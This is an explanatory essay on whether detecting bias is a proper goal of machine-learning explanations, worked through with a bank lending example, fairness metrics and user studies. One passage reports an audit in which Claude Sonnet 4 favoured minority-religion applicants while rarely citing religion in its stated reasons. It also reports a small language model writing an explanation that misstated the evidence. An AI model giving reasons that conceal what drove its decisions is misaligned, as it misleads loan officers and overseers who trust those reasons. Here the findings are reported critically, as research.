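# Bias detection as a goal of model explanations: a property of the data or an ability of the user?

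## Model explanations and the kinds of bias they might expose

An explanation of a machine-learning model is information about why the model produced a particular output, or about how it works in general. Banks, hospitals and employers use models that are too complicated for anyone to read directly, and explanations are the usual remedy. Advocates of explanations often promise that they will help people detect bias. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, reviewed 226 papers and listed bias mitigation among the design goals for systems aimed at ordinary users. Researchers disagree about whether bias detection should be a goal of explanations and about what the phrase means, partly because "explanation" and "bias" each cover several things. A bank that lends money to individuals can illustrate all of them.

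### A model that predicts repayment

The bank wants to know whether an applicant will repay. Its training data consists of records of past loans. Each record lists facts about the borrower and the loan (income, amount requested, purpose, home ownership), called features, and a label, "repaid" or "defaulted". A learning algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The bank then applies the model to new applicants, whose labels it doesn't know yet. The model's output for a new applicant is the prediction, usually a probability of default, and the bank refuses everyone above a cut-off it chooses.

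Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a model of this kind from a public set of 32,581 loan applications with eleven features each. About 22% of the borrowers had defaulted. Pratama and Tseng trained the model on four-fifths of the records and held back the rest to test its predictions.

An error is a prediction that does not match the label. We learn little from the total number of errors, because a model that predicted repayment for everybody would be right about 78% of these applications and still be useless. It is more informative to ask who bears the errors. The bank loses money when it wrongly accepts someone, while a person it wrongly refuses goes without a loan she would have repaid. The bank never finds out about a wrong refusal, because a refused loan leaves no repayment record.

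Most of the people who work with these predictions, such as loan officers, did not build the model. Explanations are supposed to help these users.

### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction. One of Pratama and Tseng's applicants was a 34-year-old renter with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow $92,000 for a venture. The model put the probability of default at 94%. In the attribution, the loan amount (+0.33) and renting (+0.12) pushed the prediction towards default, while income (−0.06) and the venture purpose (−0.07) pushed it away.

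For a very simple model, such a score can be the feature's value multiplied by the weight the model gives it. Complex models need an approximation, and Pratama and Tseng averaged the scores from two popular methods, SHAP and LIME. SHAP takes the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the features. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple model to the results. The two methods had eight of their ten most important features overall in common but ranked them differently, and the feature that LIME ranked first came eleventh under SHAP.

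A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her and suggests that she raise her balance to $14,000. This explanation is attractive because it gives her something to do, but she may infer more from it than it supports. She may save for two years and come back at 34 with $15,000, assuming that a higher balance is at least as good and that being two years older makes no difference. Günther and colleagues point out that either assumption could be false. With a random forest, a common type of model that combines many decision trees, moving further in the recommended direction can turn an approval back into a refusal.

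To explain a decision by similar cases, the bank might show the loan officer three past borrowers with nearly the same income, loan amount and purpose as the applicant, all of whom defaulted. Such explanations are easy to produce and follow, but Mohseni and colleagues warn that examples can mislead when the training data include many more cases of some kinds than others. For an unusual applicant, even the most similar past borrower may be very different.

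Concept-based explanations use ideas that people recognise but that no column in the data records, such as the tone of an application letter. The audit in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the kind of effect they could describe. The auditors had seven language models from 2025 act as loan officers, and rewrote each application to make a given concept more or less prominent. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, approved the formal-sounding versions 4.4 percentage points more often than the others, and versions that signalled good English 4.8 points more often. These are average effects, measured from outside the model. A concept-based explanation would give a loan officer similar information about a single application, for example that its formal tone counted in the applicant's favour.

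Finally, a language model can write out reasons in ordinary sentences, sometimes by putting another model's attributions into words. Pratama and Tseng used a small language model to do this for their 34-year-old loan applicant. It wrote that the applicant's age, income and venture purpose all increased the risk, although their negative scores meant that they reduced it. It also left out the size of the loan, which was by far the largest factor. This single audited case gives no failure rate, but the text was fluent, and a loan officer would have had no reason to doubt it.

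In other systems, the language model makes the decision itself and then gives its reasons, which may omit factors that influenced the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision differed within a pair, the model cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair, it cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times, treating it as an insurmountable problem in the refusal and a tolerable one in the approval.

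### One prediction or the whole model

All of these examples are local explanations, meaning that each concerns a single applicant. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all applicants. If the model is a small enough decision tree, a bank can provide a global explanation by printing the tree. For larger models, a common substitute is to average many local attributions. Pratama and Tseng did this by averaging the absolute value of each feature's score over 100 applicants.

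Because it averages across applicants, a global ranking can show that income matters but not whether it raises or lowers the predicted risk, which a person looking for bias might want to know. Income raised the predicted risk for about half of the 100 applicants and lowered it for the other half, partly because the same income can lower the risk when the loan is small and raise it when the loan is large. A local explanation gives the direction for one applicant, but it may be the opposite for another.

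Global rankings can also hide a cause. In Pratama and Tseng's ranking, a record of earlier default came sixteenth out of seventeen inputs (the eleven features become seventeen inputs because categories such as loan purpose get a column for each value). Earlier defaults affect who gets a loan, but the data also contain a credit grade that already reflects them, and the model used the grade. The ranking was accurate about the model, but someone using it to learn whether old defaults count against people would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

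### Senses of "bias"

People use "bias" to mean a fault in the data, a model's reliance on something irrelevant, or unfairness to a group. The three are often connected, but any of them can occur without the others.

Data-set bias is a systematic fault in the data. It can come from sampling. Our bank has repayment records only for people it once accepted, so if it rarely lent to the young, it has little data on how they repay. Bias can also come from the labels. If the label records a past loan officer's verdict instead of whether the borrower repaid, the model will learn to reproduce the officer's prejudices. Historical discrimination can also affect the data more indirectly. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a credit model that refuses creditworthy minority applicants because its training data reflect redlining, the practice of denying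 credit to whole neighbourhoods because of who lived there.

Some faults are accidental. Suppose the bank digitised its defaulted loans in a separate batch, and the clerks typed the dates in a different format. A model trained on this archive can predict defaults very well from the date format alone. The format is a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real bearing on it. The usual test won't catch the problem, because the records the bank kept back for testing come from the same archive, but the model will fail on new applications. Its errors are systematic, though they need not harm any particular group.

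Most people who worry about biased lending are thinking of unequal treatment of groups. A protected feature is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, on which decisions should not depend. If the model uses one directly, an attribution may show it openly. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) reproduces an explanation of a credit prediction in which the applicant's age was the second most important feature and the applicant's sex the fifth, both counting against the applicant. A loan officer who read this explanation would at least know which features to object to.

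A model can be biased against women without a column for sex, however, because it can use a proxy, a feature correlated with the protected one. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, mention postcode as a proxy for race, length of credit history for age, and university attended for gender. A model that marks down graduates of women's colleges treats women worse than men, but its attributions will list "university" rather than sex. Deleting the protected column therefore does little to remove the bias and may make it harder to see.

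Uses of the word "bias" also differ in how much disapproval they carry. Arcuschin and colleagues use it descriptively, for any systematic shift in decisions that an attribute causes, and leave it to others to judge whether the shift is wrong. On that usage, a preference for formal letters is a bias even if formality turns out to be a reasonable sign of a careful borrower. Here, model bias means a systematic tendency to treat some kinds of case differently without good reason. To detect it, a person has to notice a pattern and judge that nothing justifies it. Where the pattern came from and who should repair it are separate questions.

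### Measuring unequal treatment

Two measures of unequal treatment come up repeatedly in experiments with users. The simpler one compares acceptance rates. Demographic parity, as Goyal and colleagues calculate it, is the acceptance rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the advantaged group:

> demographic parity = (women accepted ÷ women who applied) ÷ (men accepted ÷ men who applied)

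A value of 1 means equal rates, and lower values mean that women fare worse. (Other writers use the same name, or "statistical parity", for the requirement that the rates be equal.)

Suppose five women and five men apply for loans, and the model accepts two of the women and three of the men. Goyal and colleagues showed participants these proportions in their loan experiment. The acceptance rates are 0.4 and 0.6, so parity is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67. If a loan officer reverses one rejection of a woman, both rates become 0.6 and parity is 1.

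Researchers often compare this number with 0.8, the "four-fifths" threshold used in hiring. Under the guidelines of the EEOC (2024), the US agency for equal employment, officials generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The threshold is useful for experiments but is a poor guide to current US lending law. In April 2026 the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, removed the "effects test" from its credit rules and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact, meaning unequal results without proof of intent (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The hiring guidelines may also be rescinded, as a proposal to do so has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

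Demographic parity takes no account of who would have repaid. The other common measure does, by comparing how often the model errs within each group. If "positive" means a prediction that the applicant will repay, there are two error rates to work out for each group:

> false negative rate = applicants refused who would have repaid ÷ all who would have repaid
>
> false positive rate = applicants accepted who go on to default ÷ all who would default

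The gap in error rates is the difference between the groups:

> gap = error rate for women − error rate for men

When both gaps are zero, the model satisfies what the fairness literature calls equalized odds. (Credit modellers often code default as the positive outcome, as Pratama and Tseng did, and then the two names swap.)

The example shows how the measures can differ if we also assume that three of the five women and three of the five men would repay, and that everyone the model accepted is among these six. One of the three women it refused would therefore have repaid.

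| Decisions | Demographic parity | False negative rate, women / men | False positive rate, women / men |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model made them | 0.67 | 0.33 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Officer also accepts the woman who would repay | 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Officer also accepts a woman who would default | 1 | 0.33 / 0 | 0.5 / 0 |

Either reversal brings parity to 1, but only the first helps the woman whom the model wrongly refused. The second leaves her without a loan and adds a new error. If only two of the five women had been able to repay, the model's original decisions would have contained no errors, and so no gap in either error rate, but parity would still have been 0.67. A claim that a model is biased against women may therefore be right on one measure and wrong on the other.

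The parity figure of 0.67 describes the ten loan decisions together, and no single decision shows it. The model refused three women, and reversing any one of those refusals would bring parity to 1, so no one refusal stands out as the biased decision. Each woman may have a low income or a large loan request, and the explanation of her refusal may cite that accurately.

Even ten decisions are too few to establish much. If the bank had chosen five of the ten applicants at random, it would have accepted fewer women than men half the time. Under the EEOC guidelines, a large difference may not amount to adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. If the bank accepted 200 of 500 women and 300 of 500 men, parity would again be 0.67, but chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. Detecting smaller disparities takes even more cases. Arcuschin and colleagues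 found effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points in lending, using up to 2,500 applications to establish each one.

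## Why bias detection is contested as a goal of explanations

Researchers often list bias detection as a reason to explain a model, but those who test explanations on people seldom measure it. This is partly an accident of how researchers choose what to measure. There are also serious arguments against the goal itself. The main one is that a statistical audit, which compares a model's decisions across groups, seems to detect bias better.

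### Who asks for it

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Users*, drew on earlier literature to list ten goals that might lead someone without technical training to look at an explanation. One goal is to detect bias. Others include calibrating trust, learning from the model and generating reports. They then interviewed 32 lay people for about an hour each about four imagined tasks, such as estimating the price of a house and deciding whether to buy a self-driving car. For each goal, participants picked from a set of cards the kinds of information that would help them.

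The goal of detecting bias came up 20 times. Participants could choose several cards, and they chose feature attributions, which give the reasons behind a decision, and the model's performance figures 12 times each. They chose counterfactual explanations only twice, though these were very popular with people who wanted to improve their own result. Some participants wanted to see how well the model performed for particular subgroups, or whether its training data included people like them. None of the participants had a biased model to examine, so we learn only what they expected to find useful.

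Mohseni and colleagues make bias *mitigation* a design goal for ordinary users. They also sort the ways of evaluating explanations into five kinds: users' understanding of the system, their satisfaction, their trust, their performance on a task, and computational checks that need no users. None of the five is specific to bias. Of the 42 papers they tabulated that both designed and evaluated an explainable system, only two appear to come under bias mitigation. In one of these, Binns and colleagues studied how just people felt automated decisions were. This doesn't show whether people could spot a biased model, because they can feel fairly treated by one.

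*Contextualizing User Perceptions about Biases for Human-Centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Yuan, Bi and colleagues, 2023) describes what people want when a model is biased. It draws on interviews, in Mandarin, with 24 ordinary users and 15 engineers about cases from the news, including a credit card algorithm that gave women lower limits and an image search for "CEO" that returned men. The engineers suggested plain stories in place of jargon, a short list of the factors that most affected the result, and an account of what the model leaves out, since the faults may lie there. Users wanted to know who owned the system and who stood to gain from it. Some didn't trust themselves or the developers to find the problem and wanted outside experts to audit the system. One woman did not want her bank to give reasons for a refusal, because she would feel looked down on.

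Yuan and colleagues also noticed that people whose own views matched a bias tended not to see it. One man explained a woman's low credit limit by saying that women buy more on impulse. If an attribution had shown him that the model counted the applicant's sex against her, he might well have taken it as a sign that the model worked. This observation comes only from interviews, but it suggests that users may not recognise a bias even when an explanation shows it to them.

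### What studies with users measure

*Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) reviewed 73 papers containing 77 user studies, which evaluated 30 properties in total. Eleven concern the explanation itself, such as whether users find it satisfying or compact. Seventeen concern users' interaction with the system, such as whether they trust it. The other two concern results, namely how well users perform their task and whether they discover new insights. Bias detection is not among the 30, even though the article begins with three reasons for explaining opaque models, one of which is that they may be biased or rely on spurious correlations.

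The 77 studies measured trust most often (46 studies), followed by understanding of the system (31), satisfaction with the explanation (22) and performance on the task (20).

These figures probably exaggerate the neglect of bias. Kim and colleagues searched for abstracts that mentioned explainable AI together with a word such as "meaningful", "trust", "understandable" or "interpretable", which they acknowledge favoured studies of trust and understanding. A paper on whether users can spot a sexist model might contain none of these words. The review also excluded models that work on images, although a picture that highlights what the model relied on is an obvious way to reveal a spurious cue. And some tests of bias detection could have been counted as tests of task performance, because the participants' task was to judge whether a model is fair. The review therefore shows that bias detection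 has not become a standard, separately named outcome, although several experiments have tested it.

A later review, *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025), also leaves fairness off its list of concepts. It covered 65 papers with user studies, none later than 2023, and kept only concepts that appeared in at least five of them. Fairness appeared in two. The article does add "responsible use" to Mohseni and colleagues' design goals, with bias mitigation as an example. The five-paper threshold is reasonable for describing current practice, but it keeps new outcomes off the list until they are already common. Researchers who consult the list to decide what to measure then have one more reason to measure trust. Mangold and colleagues concede that the measures developers choose may not be those that matter most to users.

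One could instead ask experts what makes an explanation good, as Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024) did for medical systems in *Explainable AI*. They ran a Delphi survey, in which experts rate a list of items, the organisers remove the low-rated ones, and the experts rate the rest. They invited 135 people, of whom 39 took part, 18 of them in both rounds. The first round presented 21 attributes from the literature and kept the 17 that more than 70% of participants rated as important. Participants proposed one more, making 18 for the second round. In that round, 97% thought it important that an explanation suit its purpose, and 94% that it be comprehensible.

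None of the 18 attributes is about bias. The closest is "transparent", which Kyrimi and colleagues define partly as helping the user notice that the system may be wrong. They do not name the four attributes that failed in the first round, so bias detection may have been one of them. The survey does mention "Ensure fair and unbiased decisions", but as an example of why someone might want an explanation, alongside debugging the model and increasing trust.

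An attribute describes the explanation itself, as "comprehensible" does, while a desired outcome is a change that the explanation should bring about in what a person knows, believes or can do. Bias detection, if it belongs anywhere, is an outcome, so its absence from a list of attributes is weak evidence that it isn't a goal of explanations. However, one expert participant thought a definition of explanation should be more about helping the user understand the prediction and "less about what the user might do with that decision". Anyone who agrees will regard finding bias as a possible use of explanations rather than their purpose.

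The survey also lacked responses from regulators and patients, the people with most reason to press for bias detection. Kyrimi and colleagues invited 17 regulators, but none responded, and they did not include patients. The survey is also not fully independent of the review of 77 studies, because Danielle Sent co-wrote both the review and the survey's journal version, Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI*.

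### Is it the right kind of goal?

One objection to "detect bias" as a goal is that it is too vague. Jin and colleagues define it as ensuring that a decision is impartial and unbiased, which gives an experimenter nothing to score. Their participants interpreted it differently. Some worried that the training data left out people like them, while one, thinking about self-driving cars, wanted to see results from night-time and unusual weather. At a bank, the phrase could refer to unequal acceptance rates or to a model that relies on the date format of old records. An explanation that revealed the reliance on date format might not help anyone find out whether women get fewer loans.

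However, trust is also vague, and it is still listed as a goal of explanations. Mangold and colleagues examined 28 questionnaires used to measure trust and found that only four included any validated questions, meaning questions that someone had checked to see whether they measure what they are supposed to. Bias detection should be easier to define and measure than trust, at least in an experiment, because the experimenter can build the model and therefore knows whether it favours men. The complaint about vagueness is a good reason to define bias detection properly before using it as a goal.

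A different objection is that "bias mitigation" and "fair and unbiased decisions" are wishes about the system, whereas an explanation gives a person information. Suppose a loan officer reads some explanations and correctly concludes that the model is biased against women. To make its decisions fairer, the bank still has to retrain the model or let her overrule it, and it may do neither. It could also repair the model without explaining anything to anyone. The fairness of the bank's decisions is therefore a poor test of its explanations. This seems right as a criticism of mitigation as a goal, but an explanation might still help someone notice a bias. Whether "bias detection" means an ability of the user or a property of the data is itself disputed.

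Even the modest version may assign bias detection to the wrong person. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) summarises a common division of people's needs by role. Developers want to debug the model, decision-makers such as loan officers want to know when to rely on it, people affected by a decision want to be able to contest it, and regulators audit for fairness. Under this division, nobody expects the loan officer to look for bias. But the roles depend on each other more than the division implies. A refused applicant needs some reason for suspicion before she can contest anything, and a regulator has to decide which of many banks to audit. The loan officer sees the application, the prediction and the explanation side by side, and so is well placed to raise the first suspicion.

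### Would an audit do better?

To audit its model for bias against women, the bank could sort last year's applications by sex and compare acceptance rates or error rates. It would not need to know how the model works. Mohseni and colleagues describe another kind of audit, in which researchers feed an algorithm new inputs, sometimes from automated accounts that imitate real users, and watch how the outputs change.

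Audits have an advantage of scale that no explanation of a single decision can match. Suppose the bank accepts about half of all applicants and wants to detect a gap of four percentage points between women and men. With 1,200 applicants of each sex, the usual 95% margin of error for the gap is

> 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,200 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,200) ≈ 0.04

or four percentage points. With fewer applicants, chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. A computer can count 2,400 decisions in an instant, but a loan officer who reads explanations one at a time will not keep such a tally in her head.

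Explanations can also conceal biases that an audit finds. Arcuschin and colleagues found a religious preference in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions that seldom showed up in its stated reasons, so a loan officer who read those reasons would have been reassured. Users seem to find audits appealing. In interviews, Jin and colleagues' participants asked for subgroup performance, and Yuan and colleagues' participants asked for outside experts. Ma reports that in an experiment by Harrison and colleagues, false positive rates helped people judge the fairness of a model that predicted reoffending.

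(Ma counts performance figures as a kind of global explanation. On that usage, a bank that shows its loan officers the results of an audit is explaining its model to them, and part of the dispute disappears. The argument for audits is really aimed at explanations of the other sort, such as attributions and counterfactuals.)

If the bank already has the data and knows which groups to compare, it is hard to see what explanations could add to the finding that acceptance rates differ. A defence of explanations has to start from cases where the bank lacks the data or doesn't know which groups to compare.

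A bias audit very often lacks group labels. A bank that does not record its applicants' religion, for example, cannot group them by it. An auditor can get around this by varying the stated religion in otherwise identical applications, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, but a person or another model must first identify religion as something to vary. The bank also lacks outcomes for the people it refused, so an audit of past loans cannot directly establish how many good borrowers the model turned away. A loan officer doesn't know those outcomes either, but she may know something that suggests a mistake, such as that the applicant has just paid off a similar loan elsewhere.

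Users also meet cases that auditors never see. For example, a model that looks at income over the past three months might refuse hotel workers who apply in winter, although they earn plenty in summer and reliably repay. The data have no column for seasonal work. An audit by sex or age might find nothing, and nobody would think to audit by season. A loan officer in a seaside town might notice that the explanations for several refusals all cite low recent income, and that the applicants all work in hotels. A handful of cases would not prove anything, but she could tell the auditors which groups to compare, and they could then count the cases.

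How often this happens is an empirical question, and there are reasons not to assume it is common. The officer has to regard the refusals as mistakes. If she thinks hotel workers are irresponsible, she may accept the refusals, much as a man in Yuan and colleagues' interviews found a lower credit limit for women natural. Much of the research on explanations also doesn't measure how well people with local knowledge would do. In 33 of the 77 studies that Kim and colleagues reviewed, the participants were lay people for whom the system was not intended. Most such participants come from online recruitment platforms and would not have the officer's memories of hotel workers to draw on.

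In 2020, Mohseni and colleagues also argued for looking beyond audits because audits take a lot of time and do not scale easily to large numbers of algorithms. Arcuschin and colleagues have since audited seven models in one study, so this objection now looks weaker than the lack of labels or of ideas about what to compare.

### Naming the use first

The disagreement over whether explanations help people detect bias is hard to settle because the claim is so general. Explanations surely help some people detect some biases, and they surely often fail too. It is more productive to define a specific use for each explanation method and ask whether the method serves it.

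Several sources recommend something like this, although not for bias in particular. Mangold and colleagues advise developers to identify the users first, then choose the goals, and only then pick research questions and measures that fit. They also cite a recommendation by Doshi-Velez and Kim to judge explanations by what people do with them, not only by what people say about them. The experts in the survey by Kyrimi and colleagues put suitability for a purpose at the top of their list.

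For the bank, a well-specified claim might be that loan officers who read attributions for 40 applications are more likely than colleagues who saw only the predictions to tell correctly whether a model marks down graduates of women's colleges. This claim could turn out to be false, unlike "explanations help people detect bias", because it specifies the users, the bias, the information they receive and the comparison that would count as success.

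It also allows a fair comparison with audits. The bank could give a third group of loan officers a table of acceptance rates by university instead of attributions. If this group did better than the officers with attributions, the bank should hand out the table. If the officers with attributions did better, that would support using attributions to look for this kind of proxy. The bank would still need a separate test of whether attributions help anyone notice the hotel workers.

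## Whether "bias detection" names a property of the data or an ability of the user

Bias detection can mean something people do, as when loan officers can tell that a model marks down graduates of women's colleges. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, collected criteria for judging explanations from fifteen earlier surveys. They write that researchers often see bias detection as a desired outcome of explanations, "when the user is able to distinguish erroneous predictions", but that one survey treats it as more of a requirement on the data set.

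Their table of criteria puts bias detection in the same row as fairness, defines both as the degree to which predictions are unbiased, and treats both as properties of the model. Within a few pages, the term therefore refers to an ability of the user, a property of the data and a property of the model. Anyone who wants to test for bias detection has to choose one of these, because testing loan officers, inspecting loan records and auditing predictions are different tasks.

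### The data-set reading

The survey that Löfström and colleagues have in mind is *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Das and Rad, 2020), which lists seven constraints that explanations should meet for real-world use. The last is bias detection, which Das and Rad cover in two sentences. They say that bias in the data should be detectable from the testing set, and that it helps if similar cases get similar explanations and cases from different populations get different ones. They apply the constraint to the explanations, even though the bias is in the data. Their claim is weaker than the one Löfström and colleagues attribute to them.

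Neither article argues that bias detection is purely a matter of what we want from data. An argument for that view might go as follows:

1. A model's biases come from the data it learned from.
2. To detect a bias is therefore to find that the data fail some requirement, such as including enough people from each group or having sound labels.
3. A requirement that data can fail is a statement of what we want of data.
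4. So "bias detection" states what we want of data, and does not belong on a list of what explanations should do for people.

The view that bias detection names a property of the data is partly right. A bank can discover an important flaw in its data, such as having hardly any records of young borrowers, without an explanation of its model. *Mapping the Potential of Explainable AI for Fairness Along the AI Lifecycle* (Deck, Schomäcker and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes eight things that people want when they ask for fair AI. One is "data fairness", which means finding and dealing with flaws in the training data. Most of this work happens while developers collect and analyse the data, before there is a model to explain.

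However, not all of a model's biases come from its data. Das and Rad themselves define bias as the result of both data collection and deficiencies in the learning algorithm. Ma mentions feature engineering, meaning the choice and construction of the model's inputs. *Assessing Gender Bias in Predictive Algorithms using eXplainable AI* (Manresa-Yee and Ramis, 2022) repeats Danks and London's list of five sources of bias, only one of which is the training data. Another is using a model in a setting it wasn't designed for. If our bank applied a model built for mortgages to small business loans, the predictions could be badly biased even if the mortgage records were flawless.

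Manresa-Yee and Ramis also describe a study by Lambrecht and Tucker of online advertisements for jobs in science and technology. The advertisements were meant for women and men equally, but more men saw them. The algorithm was designed to get the most for the advertiser's money, and young women are a more expensive audience. Better data about women would not have helped, because the prices it used were accurate.

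The argument also rests on a confusion between detecting a thing and the thing detected. A doctor who detects anaemia learns something about a patient's blood, but detecting anaemia is not a property of blood. Just as we want blood to have enough haemoglobin, we want data to be balanced and have sound labels, and we can state these goals without calling them "bias detection".

A more careful version of the data-set reading would replace detection with detectability, which is closer to what Das and Rad wrote. Data can make a bias easier or harder to find, for instance by including or omitting the group labels that auditors need. Detectability is a reasonable thing to want of a data set. It means that someone with the right skills and tools could find the bias, though a particular loan officer might not.

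### The user reading

The argument for treating bias detection as an ability is also short:

1. A desired outcome of an explanation is a change in what a person knows, believes or can do.
2. An explanation can enable a person to notice that a model makes wrong or unjustified predictions about some kind of case.
3. A person who becomes able to notice this can do something she could not do before.
4. So bias detection can be a desired outcome of an explanation.

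Others have judged explanations in the same way, which is some evidence that the definition of "desired outcome" was not chosen to produce this result. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes successful explanations by what they enable users to do. For instance, users should be able to predict what the system will do and correctly assess whether a particular output is right, and noticing a bias is a similar ability.

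Researchers do not always separate properties of users from properties of systems. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (2024) counts users' trust and satisfaction as "system's desiderata", although both are states of a person. About 60% of the publications it surveyed measured something in this category, while 30% measured whether users could take certain actions. The uncertainty about how to classify bias detection seems to be part of a wider habit of describing effects on users as features of the system.

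The user reading is weakest in its premise that explanations can enable people to notice such predictions. Because this premise is empirical, the argument shows only that bias detection can be a desired outcome, not that any given explanation achieves it. Löfström and colleagues also move rather quickly from noticing wrong predictions to noticing bias. They suggest that a user who spots errors learns how frequent they are and could then identify general patterns. Whether people can infer a pattern from the errors they happen to see is a separate question.

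The two readings overlap, because people also have to find faults in data. Mohseni and colleagues list bias mitigation as a goal for ordinary users and finding bias in data sets as a goal for AI experts. The same techniques can serve both groups, but Mohseni and colleagues think each needs separate design goals. A developer who uses explanations to find mislabelled records is also exercising an ability, though she looks at different things than a loan officer does and can change different things.

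Deck and colleagues make a similar division, listing "fairness with human oversight" separately from data fairness. The term means helping people who work with a finished model to make fairer decisions. This matters only once the model is in use, when a loan officer can no longer change the training data. They are not very optimistic about it, pointing out that human oversight does not always make decisions fairer, so the aim may sometimes be fairness *despite* oversight.

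### Four cases that separate data from model

If faulty data produce a biased model, and the model's errors give it away, it hardly matters which reading we choose. The choice matters in less convenient cases:

| Case | Are the data at fault? | Is the model biased? | Do errors, counted against the labels, reveal a bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed data, but the model ignores the skew | Yes | No | There is none to reveal |
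| Balanced data, but unequal errors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prejudiced labels | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fair model whose explanation looks unfair | No | No | There is none to reveal |

Suppose 90% of the bank's past borrowers were men, but women and men with the same income, loan amount and credit record repay equally often. A model that relies on these three features will treat both sexes alike. On the data-set reading, someone who points out the shortage of women has detected bias. But a loan officer who concluded that the model was biased against women would be wrong. The shortage is a good reason to check the model, because it had less data on women to learn from, but the check might find no bias.

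An experiment by Manresa-Yee and Ramis shows how hard it is to predict the effect of a skew in training data. They trained neural networks to recognise six emotions in images of faces, and trained one of the networks only on images of men. That network still recognised surprise well in women, and it recognised sadness in women better than a network trained on both sexes. However, it also labelled seven of the ten images of angry women as sad, and a network that overuses that label for women will correctly label most of the sad ones. The same gap in the training data did little harm for surprise and a lot for anger, which nobody could have known just by counting the women in the data.

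For a case of balanced data with unequal errors, suppose the bank has records of 500 women and 500 men, of whom 400 in each group repaid, and that all the labels are right. The model relies heavily on income over the past three months. Among the good borrowers, 100 of the women and 20 of the men had just come back from parental leave. The model refuses all of these people and accepts the other good borrowers:

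> false negative rate for women = 100 ÷ 400 = 25%
>
> false negative rate for men = 20 ÷ 400 = 5%

Suppose the records also include years of employment, and the bank could have trained a different model that used this column and accepted nearly all of these borrowers. Then the same data could produce both a biased model and an unbiased one, so the difference between them cannot lie in the data. A defender of the data-set reading therefore could not explain the bias by saying that the data must have lacked something, such as income before the leave.

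The network that Manresa-Yee and Ramis trained on both sexes comes close to being a real example. It recognised all nine happy women in the test but only five of the ten happy men. However, the test was tiny and the training data were unbalanced, with about 15,000 images of women and 8,000 of men. The results for fear show that similar error rates can hide different errors. The network was wrong about nearly all the frightened people of both sexes, but it classified eight of the nine frightened women as happy and only two of the seven frightened men.

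Prejudiced labels cause a different problem. If the labels are the verdicts of a past loan officer who was prejudiced against women, a model that copies him perfectly has an error rate of zero for both sexes when measured against those labels. The data-set reading covers this case, since the labels are what the bank needs to fix. The user reading, as Löfström and colleagues word it, does not, because there are no "erroneous predictions" for the user to distinguish. To cover it, the ability has to include noticing predictions that are unjustified even though they match the labels.

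Deck and colleagues discuss COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime and that US judges use in decisions about bail. They note that Black people are more likely to be arrested for minor offences because there are more police in Black neighbourhoods. If a new arrest counts as a new crime, the program's prediction that a Black defendant will reoffend can be correct according to its data, even if that person behaved no worse than a white defendant who was not arrested.

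The last case is a fair model whose explanation looks unfair. Suppose the bank corrects for parental leave by letting the model use the applicant's sex, so that low recent income counts less against women. The model now wrongly refuses women and men equally often. But sex appears in the attributions, and a loan officer who has learned that decisions should not depend on sex will probably object. If the bank then deletes the column for sex, the gap in wrongful refusals comes back. A separate objection is that the law may forbid a bank to use sex at all. Deck and colleagues say that attributions which highlight sensitive features provide little information about fairness, partly because other features can act as proxies for them.

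*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) criticises earlier surveys for treating explanations only as a tool for diagnosing bias and never as a source of it. The officer's mistake is an example of what those surveys left out. Nothing in the data or the predictions needs repair. The error lies in her judgement that an unbiased model was biased.

### Bias that a system makes and bias that it mirrors

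People who agree that a model treats groups differently may still disagree about whether anything is wrong with the data. In *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025) distinguish biases that a system produces from biases that it accurately mirrors, and illustrate the difference with two invented rejection letters.

In one letter, a technology company tells an applicant what counted most against her: she has less than three years' experience in the industry, she went to an all-female college, and she can't program in Java. Fahimi and colleagues classify this as a bias produced by the system. The model learned from CVs that came mostly from men, and the company could fix the bias by adding more women's CVs. The applicant can object to the point about her college without knowing what labels the model learned from, so prejudiced labels would not have prevented her from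 noticing the bias.

In the other letter, a bank tells a customer that it refused her a loan because she opened her oldest account ten years ago, has four credit cards and has no real estate loan. Owning property is a reasonable sign that someone will repay, but for historical reasons women own less of it than men. Fahimi and colleagues regard the model as an accurate reflection of an unjust society, and retraining it would not change who owns property.

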